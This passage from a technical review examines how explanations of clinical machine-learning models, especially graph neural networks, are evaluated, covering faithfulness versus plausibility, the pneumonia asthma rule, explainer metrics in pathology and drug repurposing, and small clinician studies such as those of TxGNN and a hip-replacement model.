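| Faithful and implausible | The model used something unexpected | The model has learned either a shortcut or a real pattern that is new to the clinician, and someone should find out which before anyone relies on it |
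| Unfaithful and plausible | The screen shows a sensible reason that the model did not use | Nothing about the model, and any reassurance is false |
| Unfaithful and implausible | The explainer has failed | Nothing about the model, which may be sound |

A clinician cannot tell from the screen whether an explanation is faithful, so the developers have to test this separately and report the result.

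Plausible but unfaithful explanations may be common. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the concepts cited by clinical language models, which are not graph models, had affected the models' answers. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms and 31.8% of the cited anatomical findings had. In one case, a model cited congenital dysmorphic features, but its answer depended on heart anomalies, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Dysmorphic facial features are typical of DiGeorge syndrome, so a clinician would have had no reason to doubt the citation.

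### The asthma rule

The best-known example of a useful but implausible explanation comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but Caruana (2017) recounts that a simpler model made of if-then rules learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

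This explanation was faithful, because the rule was part of the model. It was also implausible, since doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors the team asked thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Patients with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died.

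The rule was therefore accurate for patients who received that treatment. Using it to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because a hospital that sent patients with asthma home as "low risk" would have withheld the care that made their risk low. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in them. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients instead.

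Choosing the neural network's explainer by asking doctors which explanations looked right would have led the team to favour one that hid the effect of asthma. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns against judging explanations by plausibility alone and argues that implausible explanations are the really useful ones, but this is true only if they are faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects on ethical grounds to making plausibility a design goal, because people ask for an explanation to understand a decision, whereas designing for plausibility aims to persuade them that the decision is correct.

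The asthma rule was also unusually easy to catch because even a layperson would question it. Clinicians are much less likely to notice a shortcut that involves a plausible feature. If a model used opioid prescriptions mainly to identify practices that refer patients early, the explanation would highlight the prescriptions, and most GPs would see nothing wrong.

### Measuring what pathologists look for

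Asking experts to inspect every explanation is slow and subjective, so some researchers score explanations with metrics based on clinical knowledge. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* did this for cell graphs of breast tissue. The dataset had 4,391 image regions averaging about 1,500 cell nuclei each, and the GNN classified each region as benign, atypical or malignant.

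The researchers chose five properties that pathologists use: the size, shape, shape variation, density and staining texture of nuclei. For each explainer, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take the 5 most important nuclei in every region, then the top 10, and so on up to 50.
2. Plot how each property is distributed among these nuclei in each class.
3. Measure the distance between the distributions for each pair of classes, such as benign and malignant. A large distance means that the highlighted nuclei differ clearly between the two.
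4. Ask three pathologists to rank the five properties by their relevance to each pair, and correlate this ranking with the distances.

The table shows the sum of the results for the three pairs of classes, so perfect agreement with the pathologists would be 3. GraphLRP works backwards through the model's layers to divide the model's output among the nodes.

| Explainer | Average separation of the classes | Agreement with pathologists |
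|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.80 | 1.14 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5.85 | 1.16 |
| GraphLRP | 4.44 | −0.87 |
| Random nuclei | 3.00 | −0.86 |

GNNExplainer found the nuclei that differed most between classes, while Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists. GraphLRP agreed with them no better than a random choice of nuclei. The random baseline makes these results much more informative than the scores alone.

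The agreement scores are imprecise, however, because each correlation uses only five properties. The highest correlation for any pair was 0.59, but with five points a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. No explainer had a correlation above zero for benign against atypical tissue, which was also the hardest pair for the model to tell apart.

Neither score measures faithfulness. A program could pick the largest nuclei whenever the model predicted "malignant" and the smallest whenever it predicted "benign". Its selections would separate the classes by size extremely well, even though the program used nothing from the model except its prediction.

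### Finding known cancer genes

Another approach is to check whether an explanation leads to genes already linked to the disease. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a GNN to distinguish 1,109 breast cancer samples from 113 normal tissue samples. The nodes were proteins, the edges were known associations between them, and each node carried the activity of the corresponding gene. The model's balanced accuracy was 89.7%.

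The researchers looked at four well-known cancer genes: TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. Integrated gradients gave all four an importance of zero but gave high importance to many of their neighbours. Higgins and colleagues therefore designed a score for a gene's surroundings,

$$\text{HubScore} = \frac{\text{mean importance at 1 step} + \text{mean importance at 2 steps}}{2 \times \text{mean importance at 3 or more steps}},$$

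and ranked about 11,000 proteins by it. They also combined several explainers into a consensus, first with weights they chose themselves and then with weights tuned to improve the results.

| Gene | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | Consensus | Tuned consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 79 | 8,611 | 5 | 5 |
| BRCA1 | 900 | 8,948 | 149 | 72 |
| ESR1 | 20 | 6,714 | 70 | 70 |
| MYC | 27 | 7,718 | 151 | 54 |

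The consensus ranks are less impressive than they look because they are partly circular. Higgins and colleagues based the formula on the pattern they had seen around these four genes, then used the same genes to show that it worked. A fairer test would use cancer genes that were not used to design or tune the score.

Node degree is a larger problem. TP53 and its direct neighbours total more than 2,000 proteins. Cancer genes have many connections partly because of their role in the cell and partly because researchers have studied them so much. An explainer or score that favours well-connected nodes will therefore highlight well-known cancer genes, whatever the model learned.

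Higgins and colleagues tested for this bias and concluded that the consensus greatly reduced it. Degree explained 19.6% of the variation in the scores from integrated gradients, but only 2.3% for the consensus. However, these figures measure how well a straight line fits the scores, and a few consensus scores are so large (983 for TP53, against 28 for BRCA1) that a line would fit badly even if the genes' ranking closely followed their degree. The rank correlation with degree, which is what matters for a ranking, was 0.72 for integrated gradients, 0.69 for the consensus and 0.79 for the tuned consensus. By this measure, the consensus hardly changed the bias and the tuned consensus made it worse.

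TP53 still ranked fifth after the researchers subtracted the straight-line effect of degree. This is weak reassurance because that effect explained little of the score. They acknowledge that degree strongly influences the ranking and call for degree-matched controls, which would compare each cancer gene with genes that have about as many connections but no known role in cancer. If TP53 ranked no higher than those genes, its rank would not be evidence of a link to cancer.

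Higgins and colleagues also looked up which biological processes the top 100 genes belong to. The genes ranked highest by integrated gradients were mostly involved in protein production, those ranked highest by simple gradients in nerve signalling, and those ranked highest by the consensus in immune responses and growth signals familiar from breast cancer. They prefer the consensus for this reason, although they concede that protein production may also be relevant to the disease. Tumour cells grow quickly and need a lot of protein, so a model that separates tumours from normal tissue might well rely on genes for protein production. If it does, integrated gradients would explain the model more faithfully than the consensus, even though the explanation seems less plausible.

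### Recovering how a drug works

Explanations of drug predictions can be compared with known mechanisms. *KG-bench* (Wei, Sasi and colleagues, 2026) trained GNNs on the June 2021 version of a knowledge graph of drugs, diseases, genes and biological pathways, then tested them on drug–disease links that appeared in later versions. It used GNNExplainer to explain one model's predictions and checked the explanations in three ways.

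They first compared the importance scores with random values on the same subgraphs and found a clear difference (p < 0.001). This is weak evidence, because almost any systematic pattern would differ from random values, including a preference for well-connected nodes. They also removed the 20% of nodes with the highest importance, which reduced the model's performance by 0.136, compared with 0.051 for random nodes. This is better evidence because it tests whether the model used the highlighted nodes, although removal has the problems already described.

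The third check was a bootstrap, which drew 1,000 new samples from the existing results to estimate how much an average might vary. The average importance was 0.617 for therapeutic areas such as "endocrine system diseases" (95% interval 0.615 to 0.619) and 0.387 for genes (95% interval 0.386 to 0.387). The narrow intervals show that the averages across drug–disease pairs are precise, but they do not show that any single explanation is correct.

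These averages suggest that the model relied more on broad categories than on genes. Yet the example Wei and colleagues describe in detail is about a gene. The model scored anakinra, an anti-inflammatory drug, 0.911 as a treatment for chronic bronchitis. The researchers examined 100 paths between the drug and the disease and found IL1R1, the receptor that anakinra blocks, in every one. They take this to confirm that the model captured how the drug works.

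However, the graph already contains edges from drugs to their known targets. If IL1R1 is anakinra's only target in the graph, every path that leaves the drug through a target must pass through IL1R1, even in an untrained model. A patent for using anakinra in a related lung disease, which was not in the training data, supports the prediction more independently, but it isn't evidence that the model used this mechanism.

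The same circularity can affect patient graphs. Lin and colleagues took edges from SNOMED CT, so if a reviewer found that their model's explanations agreed with SNOMED CT, the agreement could reflect those edges.

Here too, a model could do well by favouring well-connected drugs and diseases, because those in true pairs had an average of 61.3 connections, against 17.3 in the random pairs used as negative examples. Two findings suggest that the number of connections does not fully explain the results. GNNExplainer's importance scores had almost no correlation with how well connected the nodes were (0.044). And when Wei and colleagues reassigned drugs to diseases at random, while keeping the number of links for each, all six GNNs did no better than chance.

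That reshuffling would also be a good control for the explanations. If IL1R1 still appeared in every path after the model was trained on reshuffled drug–disease links, its appearance in the original paths would not be evidence that the model had learned the drug's mechanism.

### Recorded triggers and expected regions

Patient data seldom include an independent record of the right explanation for a prediction. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) found a partial exception in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*. An Australian hospital's monitoring system raised a red flag when a patient deteriorated and recorded the trigger, such as low oxygen saturation. The researchers trained models on tables of vital signs, not graphs, to predict a red flag within eight hours. For each correct prediction, they checked whether the explainer's top feature matched the recorded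 trigger.

The top feature matched clinical knowledge in 48% of cases for SHAP on a tree-based model, 69% for SHAP on a neural network, and 73% for a method that traces the neural network's output back to its inputs. These figures rose to between 75% and 80% when the researchers left out cases in which the top feature was administrative, mainly length of stay.

Leaving those cases out makes sense if the goal is to measure how often a highlighted vital sign is the right one. But it removes 37% of the cases for the tree-based model, all of them mismatches, and this alone raises the result from 48% to 76%. A clinician using the model would also see the explanations for those cases.

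A match rate also needs a baseline. If low oxygen saturation caused 60% of the red flags, an explainer that highlighted oxygen saturation for every patient would match 60% of the time. The trigger also happens after the prediction, so it can't show what the model used. If a model correctly predicted a drop in oxygen from the length of stay, a faithful explanation would count as a mismatch. Brankovic and colleagues, who discussed the clinical implications with one specialist, conclude that such explanations are not yet trustworthy enough to guide treatment but might help when a clinician knows little about the patient. The later version of their paper is *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024).

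Researchers can check whether explanations of predictions from images and heart traces fall on the expected region. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, studied the QT interval, a part of the electrocardiogram (ECG) that can warn of a dangerous heart rhythm when it is too long. They trained two identical networks on images of single heartbeats, one using ordinary black-and-white traces and the other using the same traces with the area under the QT interval coloured to indicate risk. They then tested eight explainers on both networks, using ECGs from people with epilepsy.

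On the black-and-white network, the explainer Guided Backpropagation scored 0.805 for localisation (how well the explanation concentrates on the QT region) and 0.800 for stability. Its faithfulness score was −0.116, meaning that altering the highlighted parts did not lower the predicted risk. A cardiologist would have seen an explanation that consistently highlighted the right region but did not show what the model used.

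Part of the reason is that this network missed 102 of the 125 at-risk heartbeats in the first round of ECGs. When the predicted risk is already low, altering the image can't lower it much. On the 20 heartbeats that both networks classified correctly, the colour network's explanations were no longer more faithful than the other network's. But the explainer still highlighted the QT region when the network missed an at-risk heartbeat, so a good localisation score was not evidence that the network had interpreted the region correctly.

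Colour raised the localisation score to 0.897, but some of the gain may result from the experiment's design. The colours come from the same clinical chart the researchers used to label heartbeats as at risk, and they fill the region that counts as correct. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that the colours may attract the highlighting, and suggest repeating the experiment with an arbitrary colour scheme.

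### A discovery or an error?

All these tests count a departure from current knowledge as a failure. That is a sensible default, because unexpected explanations are probably errors more often than discoveries. But these tests can't distinguish errors from discoveries, so researchers who hope to learn something new from a model need another way to tell them apart.

Suppose an explainer highlights hypertension in a model that predicts hip replacement. The first step is to test whether the explanation is faithful, since a mistake by the explainer needs no medical interpretation. If the model does use hypertension, the next step is to look for a shortcut in how the data came about, such as the earlier referrals in the invented case. Researchers can test the model in practices where that shortcut doesn't exist. If hypertension still improves the predictions there, that particular shortcut is unlikely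 to be the reason it helps, and a causal study may be worthwhile.

The asthma rule would probably have failed such a test, because patients with asthma would have been more likely to die than the model predicted in a hospital that gave them no special treatment.

### How to run a fair expert review

Asking clinicians to judge explanations is more flexible than checking them against a fixed list of genes or regions, but a careless review can make almost any explainer look good. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes an earlier evaluation of software that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. One clinician, who could see the assigned code, rated explanations from four methods as informative or not. The clinician could easily find a passage informative because it mentioned the diagnosis, whether or not the software had used that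 passage. The 2021 study then trained a classifier to predict how this clinician would rate new explanations, so one person's judgements became the standard for later methods.

A better review has these steps:

1. **Choose the cases at random**, and include wrong predictions as well as correct ones.
2. **Prepare decoys.** Each case has the real explanation, a random selection of the same size from the patient's record, and an explanation that the software produced for another patient. The other patient should have similar items on record, or the raters will spot the mismatch at once.
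3. **Blind the raters.** They see the explanations in random order and don't know which is real or which method produced it.
4. **Collect ratings before showing the prediction.** The raters read the record, note which items they consider important for the outcome, and only then rate the explanations.
5. **Use several raters who work independently**, and report how far they agree.

The random decoys show how often an explanation looks plausible by chance. Three of the invented patient's five recorded items relate to joint pain, so an explainer that picked two items at random would pick two of these 30% of the time, and the GP would probably accept that explanation. The decoys from other patients test whether the explanation is specific to this patient. An explainer that highlighted osteoarthritis and painkillers for everyone might easily beat random selections but would do no better than a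 similar patient's explanation.

Hiding the prediction matters because people easily find reasons for a conclusion they already have. A rater who sees a predicted risk of 0.80 looks for signs of high risk and is likely to accept any that the explanation contains. Researchers can measure this effect by showing the prediction afterwards and asking for a second rating.

Raw agreement between raters can be misleading when most explanations get the same rating. If two clinicians each call 80 of 100 explanations plausible, they will agree on 68 by chance (64 that both accept and 4 that both reject). If they actually agree on 74, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is

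$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.19,$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ratings as inconsistent as these would be a poor basis for choosing an explainer, even though the raters agreed three times out of four.

A review of this kind still measures only plausibility. Adding explanations from a model with randomised weights would bring it closer to testing faithfulness. If clinicians found these explanations as convincing as the real ones, their approval could not depend on what the model had learned.

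### Tiers of evidence

In *Clinical XAI*, Mesinovic and Zhu (2026) reviewed 97 studies of explainable risk prediction published between 2019 and 2024, covering health records, text, images and genetic data. Only a minority reported any validation with clinicians, and the studies reported agreement between raters inconsistently. In an earlier version of the review, *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) asked researchers to state whether a clinician had validated the explanations and whether a simpler model would perform as well.

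The 2026 review proposes three tiers of evidence:

| Tier | What researchers test | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Agreement with medical knowledge, and review by experts | Recovery of known risk factors, clinicians' ratings |
| Decision impact | Whether the explanation changes clinicians' decisions | Accuracy, time, confidence |
| Workflow integration | What happens in routine care | Use of the system, patient outcomes |

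The tiers give researchers a clear order of work, and they make it harder to present a few plausible examples as proof of clinical value. But both parts of the minimum standard concern plausibility, so an unfaithful explanation could meet it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) recommends assessing plausibility and faithfulness independently, and adds that an explanation should contain what the clinician needs for the task. A developer who followed both proposals would test explanations for faithfulness first, then ask clinicians to review only those that passed.

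## What happened when graph explanations were shown to clinicians?

Few developers of graph-based clinical models have shown their explanations to clinicians. Hancox and colleagues did so for their hip-replacement model and also scored the same explanations automatically. The display that clinicians most often called easiest to read was the one that depended least on what the model had learned.

### Four ways to display one prediction

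The model's patient graph has no visit nodes. Its edges run directly from the codes at one visit to the codes at the next. The doctoral thesis behind the study, Hancox's *Temporal Graph-based Convolutional Neural Networks for Electronic Health Records* (2025), describes the graph as a stack of up to 200 tables, one for each step in the record, with 518 codes along each side. If a patient has code $i$ at one visit and code $j$ at the next, the cell for that pair holds

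$$G(i,j,k) = e^{-\gamma t_k},$$

where $t_k$ is the time between the two visits and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the value fades as the gap grows. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 per month, for example, the invented patient's edge from knee osteoarthritis to hypertension eight months later would have a value of 0.45. The edge from hypertension to the opioid a year after that would have a value of 0.30.

The model's first layer slides filters along this record. Each filter covers a few consecutive visits at a time, multiplies the values there by its weights and adds up the results. The sums from one filter form a feature map, which has high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers turn the feature maps into a predicted risk.

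Hancox and colleagues built four displays from these parts:

- Grad-CAM (ReLU) weights the feature maps by their gradients and highlights only the visits that raise the risk.
- Grad-CAM (abs) does the same but ignores the sign, so it also highlights visits that lower the risk.
- Fm-act skips the gradients and treats the values in a feature map as the importance of each visit.
- Edge-act multiplies a filter's weights by the patient's graph and scores each edge.

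Fm-act and edge-act each come in three versions. One uses the mean of all the feature maps or filters, and another uses the median. The "max" version uses only the feature map whose peak differs most on average between patients who had a hip replacement and patients who did not, or that map's filter.

Both fm-act and edge-act use only the first layer. A pattern that gets a strong response there may raise the prediction, barely affect it or lower it, and the displays would look the same in each case.

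### The automatic scores

The researchers computed three scores on 10,486 patients, half of whom had a hip replacement within five years. For sensitivity, they altered a code in the record and measured how much the explanation changed. They also added random noise to the model's weights and measured the change again, a form of the weight randomisation test. Sparsity is the share of visits or edges with no highlighting. The paper defines it as the share that is not zero, but its results only make sense if it is the share that is zero. The researchers treat higher scores as better on all three measures.

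| Display | What it scores | Sensitivity | Change after noise in the weights | Sparsity | In the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (ReLU) | Visits | 4.59 | 4.40 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Grad-CAM (abs) | Visits | 5.80 | 2.16 | 0.00 | Yes, 1 vote |
| Fm-act, mean | Visits | 6.05 | 2.25 | 0.00 | No |
| Fm-act, median | Visits | 5.96 | 1.65 | 0.00 | No |
| Fm-act, max | Visits | 6.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 | Yes, 15 votes |
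| Edge-act, mean | Edges | 25.00 | 9.82 | 0.53 | No |
| Edge-act, median | Edges | 23.64 | 4.40 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Edge-act, max | Edges | 23.78 | 15.89 | 0.51 | No |

Hancox and colleagues conclude that edge-act did best, but its scores are not comparable with the others. The scores in the first five rows are shares of the total influence among a patient's visits, while those in the last three are shares among edges, and a patient may have more or fewer edges than visits. The percentages can also exceed 100 if some edges have negative scores.

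The sensitivity tests also differed. For the visit displays, the researchers added a random code to a visit and measured how much that visit's share changed. For edge-act, they replaced one code with another and measured the change in the edge leading to it. A large change is almost guaranteed, because the replacement moves the edge to another cell of the table, where a different filter weight applies. The noise test also has to change edge-act's result, because it adds noise to the filter weights and edge-act multiplies the record by those weights. This happens whether or not the filter matters to the prediction.

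The result for max fm-act holds despite this objection because it can be compared with the other visit displays. Its explanations changed by 0.03 percentage points when the weights changed, while the next lowest figure is 1.65, about 55 times as much. Yet it had the highest sensitivity of the five visit displays. Its explanations depend on the patient's record but hardly at all on the model, so a clinician might see nearly the same explanation from a model that had learned something quite different.

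Hancox and colleagues rightly warn that the noise test depends on the type and amount of noise, which is a reason not to read much into the difference between 2.16 and 2.25. But this doesn't account for max fm-act's poor result, since the same procedure had a much larger effect on every other display.

Another problem with all of these averages is that they come from the 10,486 patients the researchers used to train the model, whose histories were short. According to Hancox, half of them had three records or fewer, whereas the median in the separate test data was 27. The averages are therefore weak evidence about long histories, which gave clinicians the most trouble.

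None of the three scores directly tests faithfulness. Hancox and colleagues write that their methods cannot be falsified without human interpretation, but a deletion test, though imperfect, could have shown that a display was wrong without asking a clinician.

### What seven clinicians thought

Seven clinicians completed a survey about five patients. For each patient, they saw the predicted risk and all four displays, then chose the display they found easiest to interpret. Fm-act received 15 of the 35 votes, Grad-CAM (abs) received one, and the other two displays received the remaining 19 between them.

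The published paper's account of the vote does not specify which version of fm-act was used. A caption elsewhere in the paper labels display (c), which was fm-act in the survey, as "max fm-act", and the thesis states that max fm-act won. So the clinicians' favourite was the version that scored 0.03. The same caption labels the edge display as the median version, so the clinicians probably never saw the version that scored 15.89.

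The vote is weak evidence of a general preference, because three clinicians who chose fm-act for every patient would account for all 15 votes. It does illustrate why ease of reading can't stand in for faithfulness. The clinicians liked how fm-act's colours separated the nodes, but a colour scheme can be clear even if the numbers behind it don't accurately reflect how the model made its prediction.

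In the end, Hancox and colleagues preferred median edge-act and Grad-CAM (ReLU) to fm-act, because fm-act highlights every visit and would be hard to read when a patient has a long record. They also report that fm-act is more prone to false highlighting. This seems a better reason to reject it than clutter, which a designer could fix.

In the thesis, Hancox found that Grad-CAM's weights were concentrated on the most recent visits and close to zero elsewhere. Recent visits may well influence the model's predictions most, but a display that highlights them for nearly everyone gives a GP little information about a particular patient.

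The survey also asked about the displays as a whole:

| Question | Answers from seven clinicians |
|---|---|
| How far did the graphs support your understanding of the model's decision-making? | Greatly 1, moderately 2, slightly 3, neutral 1 |
| How useful are they for decisions in a clinical setting? | Very useful 1, somewhat useful 1, neutral 3, somewhat useless 2 |

The paper concludes that clinicians found the displays useful for explaining predictions but too complex for clinical decisions. The conclusion about complexity is fair, but calling the displays useful is generous, because the most common answer was that the graphs "slightly" supported understanding. The clinicians were also rating their own understanding of the model. A stricter test would have been to have them predict how the risk would change if, say, a prescription were missing, and then check their answers against the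 model.

Clinicians' satisfaction fell as patients' histories grew longer, and the two longest graphs received the worst feedback. Their comments suggest that the layout was too crowded for a GP appointment and that a short summary of the main factors would be more practical. Hancox considered seven respondents too few to test statistically whether satisfaction was linked to history length.

In 57% of the answers, the clinicians agreed that the trajectories met their expectations. This figure is hard to interpret because the question was whether any display did not fit a trajectory the clinician would expect, and each display showed the patient's history as well as the highlighting. A clinician might have approved of the highlighting or just found the history ordinary. The study also had no random highlighting for comparison, and the clinicians could see the predicted risk when they answered.

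The clinician who questioned the link between hypertension and hip replacement had found a gap in the displays. Three of the four show how much an item influences the prediction but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk, so a clinician could easily read a strongly coloured "hypertension" as a reason for high risk. Hancox reports that hypertension appeared more often in the common subgraphs of low-risk patients. The paper's example is a patient with hypertension and knee osteoarthritis whose predicted risk was only 3.61% and who did not have a hip replacement. Perhaps the model treats hypertension as a sign of lower risk, for instance because it is common in records with few joint problems.

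### Most explanations occurred only once

The researchers then looked for patterns across patients. They took every connected subgraph of edges with a median edge-act score above zero and counted how often each one appeared. Of the 13,383 different subgraphs they found, 10,594 (79.2%) appeared only once.

A GP could not learn from experience how often most of these explanations are followed by surgery, because that requires earlier patients with the same subgraph. Hancox also compared the subgraphs in the training and test data and found that only about 8% occurred in both. The fact that subgraphs rarely repeat doesn't show that the explainer is unstable. The largest had 76 nodes, and two long histories that differ by a single code count as different subgraphs.

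The most frequent subgraph among high-risk patients was a non-opioid painkiller followed by an anti-inflammatory drug. Hancox and colleagues infer from this and similar subgraphs that prescriptions strongly influence the model. Frequency is poor evidence for this because, as Hancox acknowledges, prescriptions are also among the most common entries in the records. The thesis includes a better test, in which training the model without prescriptions lowered the AUC from 0.967 to 0.913, so prescriptions carry information that the other codes cannot fully replace.

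### TxGNN: judging whether a drug might work

Huang and colleagues went further in their study of TxGNN, the model that ranks existing drugs for new uses, by measuring whether people gave the right answer. For one rare disorder of water balance, TxGNN suggested amyl nitrite, and the explanation was a path from the drug to the disease through the gene *NPR1*, congestive heart failure and the gene *AVPR2*.

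An explainer called GraphMask selects the edges. For each message passed along an edge, a small network either keeps the message or replaces it with a learned substitute. The network is trained to replace as many messages as possible while keeping the prediction within a set margin of the original.

There is some evidence that the selected edges are faithful. The model's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.890 with the whole graph, 0.886 with only the edges that scored above 0.5, and 0.628 with only the other edges. However, the selected edges made up 14.9% of the graph's roughly eight million edges, or about 1.2 million. A clinician sees a few short paths, and this test cannot show whether those paths account for the prediction.

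The user study had 12 participants: five practising doctors, five clinical researchers with medical degrees, and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Huang and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts, Slack channels and mailing lists. Each participant judged 16 predictions, 12 of which were correct, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Some predictions came with the explanation and others with only the model's confidence score, and the order varied between participants.

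| | Prediction and score only | With the explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54% | 79% | 0.044 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.004 |
| Average time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds | 0.001 |

The explanations may have raised accuracy mostly by making participants more willing to agree with the model. A participant who accepted every prediction would have been right 75% of the time.

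The percentages correspond to 52 and 76 correct judgements out of 96. If the two conditions had the same mix of predictions, 72 of the 96 predictions shown with explanations were correct and 24 were wrong. Participants could have reached 76 by accepting all 72 correct predictions and rejecting only 4 of the wrong ones, or by accepting 60 correct predictions and rejecting 16 wrong ones. In the first case the explanations would have been dangerous with a less accurate model, while in the second they would have been a safeguard.

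Huang and colleagues report that participants were more confident in correct predictions when they saw the explanation. This could mean that the explanation helped them recognize correct predictions, or that it made them more willing to agree with the model whether or not it was right.

Even if the explanations improved experts' judgement, the improvement might not come from understanding the model. The paths contain medical facts, such as which genes a drug acts on, and experts could use these facts to judge the drug independently. A useful control would show participants other true paths between the same drug and disease, chosen without the explainer. If participants did just as well with those, the benefit would come from the facts in the knowledge graph.

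The p-values are not adjusted for the number of tests. With three outcomes, a simple correction lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and only the results for confidence and time would remain significant. The firmest findings are therefore that participants felt more confident and took three times as long. The preprint's introduction lists "time efficiency" among the areas where the explanations performed well, which is hard to reconcile with its own results. Elsewhere, Huang and colleagues explain the extra time more favourably, as time spent relating the explanation to medical knowledge. The extra time would be acceptable in drug research but much less so in a ten-minute appointment.

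After the task, 11 of the 12 agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable, and eight said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations. Huang and colleagues call the study a pilot and recommend a larger one.

### Choosing a format that experts like

TxGNN's display grew out of DrugExplorer, which Wang, Huang and colleagues designed with biomedical experts (*Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, 2022). They began with a prototype for COVID-19 drugs that used GNNExplainer. They then worked out how experts reason about drugs, and after that chose to present explanations as paths. Users can view these paths one by one or grouped by type, such as all paths from a drug through a gene to a disease.

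The design work included a comparison of three visual presentations, and users' feedback favoured paths. This helps in choosing a format, but because all three contained an explanation, the comparison can't show whether an explanation is better than none. Matching the format to experts' own reasoning makes explanations easier to check, but also easier to believe when they are wrong.

Other evaluations of explanations from medical knowledge graphs are smaller or further from clinical practice. In *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), two life sciences graduates rated ten explanations from a new method, REx, alongside ten from an older one, MINERVA, and preferred REx in all ten cases. In a student thesis, Zwart reorganised a knowledge graph to make its explanations clearer, but questionnaires showed no significant improvement. Zwart suspects that the explanation's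 presentation matters as well as the graph's structure.

In *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026), clinicians and cancer researchers graded the top 30 drugs that TxGNN and a newer model proposed for each of five cancers. They were judging the evidence for the drugs, so the results don't show whether TxGNN's explanations help.

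A student thesis by Orlowska compared a Bayesian network, a graph of the probable dependencies between variables, with simpler displays. Clinicians from emergency and infectious disease departments found the network neither comprehensible nor helpful. They rated SHAP's list of feature scores the easiest to understand and the most helpful. Orlowska cautions that the findings need more data, and a Bayesian network is not an explanation of a GNN. Still, the result agrees with the request from Hancox's clinicians for a short summary. Such a summary would suit a busy GP, but it would leave out the connections between visits.

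### What studies of this size can show

A survey of seven people is a good way to find faults. If a problem would bother 30% of clinicians, there is a 92% chance that it will bother at least one of seven. The complaints about crowded graphs and the question about hypertension are therefore worth acting on.

A sample of seven clinicians is too small to estimate reliably how many would benefit. Two of the seven (29%) found the hip displays useful for decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 71%.

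Of these studies of graph-based models, only the TxGNN study compared people's judgements with and without an explanation and checked them against correct answers, but its participants were assessing drugs for diseases, not treating patients. The clinicians in the hip-replacement survey gave opinions but did not have to choose between referral, physiotherapy and waiting.

Measuring such choices takes far more data. Researchers would need about 360 decisions with the explanation and 360 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct decisions. The TxGNN evaluation had 96 of each. Researchers would need more if each clinician made several decisions, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Studies that large exist for models of medical images and tabular data.

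## Do clinicians decide better with an explanation than with the prediction alone?

Many studies compare clinicians who see a prediction and its explanation with clinicians who have no AI, and so attribute the prediction's effect to the explanation. A fair test would compare clinicians who see both with clinicians who see the prediction alone.

In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours on 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heat map of the influential regions. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, report that the surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The prediction therefore accounts for 5.2 of the 6.0 percentage points gained. The heat map added the other 0.8 points, or about seven more correct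 answers in 875 readings, which was not a statistically significant difference. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heat map, 31% were wrong.

All the experiments in this section used medical images, not graphs, so their results apply to patient graphs only in part.

### Ten clinicians estimate gestational age

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in three stages. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. They judged 65 images at each stage, with at least 24 hours between stages. In stage 1 they worked without the model, in stage 2 they saw its estimate, and in stage 3 they also saw an explanation.

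The model compares parts of the new image with parts of images from its training data. Its explanation shows the matching parts side by side, with heat maps, so a clinician can see that "this looks like that". The model is self-explainable because it computes its estimate from these comparisons. The display showed only the most important comparisons, which covered about 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

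| Stage | Mean error (days) | Change from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 | |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 | −7.8 (p = 0.008) |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 | −1.4 (p = 0.6) |

The prediction again accounted for most of the improvement. The model's mean error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had always copied its estimate.

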